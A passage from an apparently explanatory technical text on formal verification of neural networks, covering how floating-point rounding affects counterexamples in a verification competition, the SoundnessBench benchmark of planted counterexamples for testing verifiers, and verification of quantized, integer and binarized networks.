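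### When two machines disagree about a counterexample

Rounding also affects counterexamples. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one that required a violation on the organisers' machine and one that also accepted counterexamples that came within 0.000001 of a violation. The table counts the answers in the regular track that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample.

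| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The total number of errors rose from 62 to 495, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking. All 433 additional errors were "proved" verdicts that a newly accepted counterexample contradicted. Most came from SobolBox, which is not meant to be sound, but 51 came from other tools.

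These figures don't show how many of the verdicts were wrong, because a tolerance changes which inputs count as counterexamples. For example, the small network satisfies the property "output at most 1", but at x = 1 its output is exactly 1, which is within 0.000001 of a violation. With the tolerance, x = 1 counts as a counterexample, and a correct proof of the property counts as a mistake.

Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule for 2026 under which a counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly, and a fixed version of the software calculates the output. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample against a tool that reported a proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers without a penalty for either. Ladner and colleagues call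 the rule a compromise because the reference output is itself calculated with rounding.

### Testing the verifiers

Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs, and on hard queries nobody knows the right answer. For example, in 2023 Marabou reported proofs for every query in the benchmark of small transformers, but those results later turned out to be unsound.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) address this by training networks with counterexamples that they plant in advance. For each chosen input, they pick a point near the edge of the allowed box and a wrong label for it. They then train the network to give the wrong label at that point, but only by a small margin, and the right label at every other point that an attack tries. Afterwards they discard any planted counterexample that much stronger attacks can find.

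The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It also includes ordinary queries so that developers can't assume every property fails. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs.

A verifier that reports a proof for any of these 206 properties has a bug. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false proofs when they split on neuron phases, all on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small patch of values with its average. Both tools use the auto_LiRPA library, which handled only non-overlapping patches correctly and computed wrong bounds without warning when patches overlapped. Its developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on networks with smooth activation functions or attention. Marabou's developers suspect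 its connection to the Gurobi optimiser, but the cause remains unknown.

When two leading tools agree on a competition result, their agreement is weak evidence if both depend on the shared library. Passing SoundnessBench is also limited evidence, because a verifier that times out on every query would pass. Proof certificates would give stronger evidence, and the competition's organisers hope to require them eventually, but a certificate for the exact network does not close the implementation gap.

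### Verifying the code that runs

The direct solution is to verify the inference code itself. CBMC and ESBMC, two model checkers for C programs, unroll each loop a limited number of times and translate the program into a formula for a logical solver. The formula includes the exact rounding of every operation. The loops in a feedforward network's code run a known number of times, so the checkers can unroll them completely without missing any behavior.

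The difficulty is the size of the formula. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, each used in one multiplication. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes up to 24 × 24 = 576 single-bit products, so the whole network takes up to about 7.5 million, before any additions or rounding. The tool can simplify some of this because the weights are fixed, but the solver still works with individual bits, while a network verifier has to decide at most 300 phases.

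Rounding also removes the structure that network verifiers depend on. Even with the phases fixed, a rounded network computes a step function with tiny steps, not an affine map, so linear programming does not directly apply. Cordeiro and colleagues add that a complete check would need the low-level code of every library involved.

Quantized networks that use integers avoid part of the problem, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no intermediate sum is cut off at a limit. If an 8-bit calculation cuts off sums at 127, then 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 from left to right and 100 if the subtraction comes first. Implementations can avoid this by storing intermediate sums with more bits.

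Jia and Rinard describe a way to get exact results on floating-point hardware. If all weights and neuron values are multiples of 0.01, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 0.0001. As long as the accumulated rounding error is below 0.00005, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 recovers the exact answer, so every implementation gives the same result.

The verifier then has to handle integers. Cordeiro and colleagues report that existing tools use integer programming or SMT solving over bits. Neither is easy, because an 8-bit neuron output can take 256 values, whereas a ReLU has only two phases.

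Binarized networks go furthest, with weights and neuron values that are only 1 or −1. A neuron with three inputs a, b and c, all with weight 1, outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1:

(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)

A network built from such neurons is a Boolean formula, so an ordinary SAT solver can handle it without real-number arithmetic. Computer scientists developed these solvers for similar problems in hardware.

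Binarizing a network usually reduces its accuracy. The 2025 competition included three binarized networks that recognise German traffic signs. Two also contain some real-valued parameters and label 95% to 96% of the signs correctly, while the purely binary one labels 82% correctly. It also receives smaller images, so the binary parameters may not account for the whole difference.
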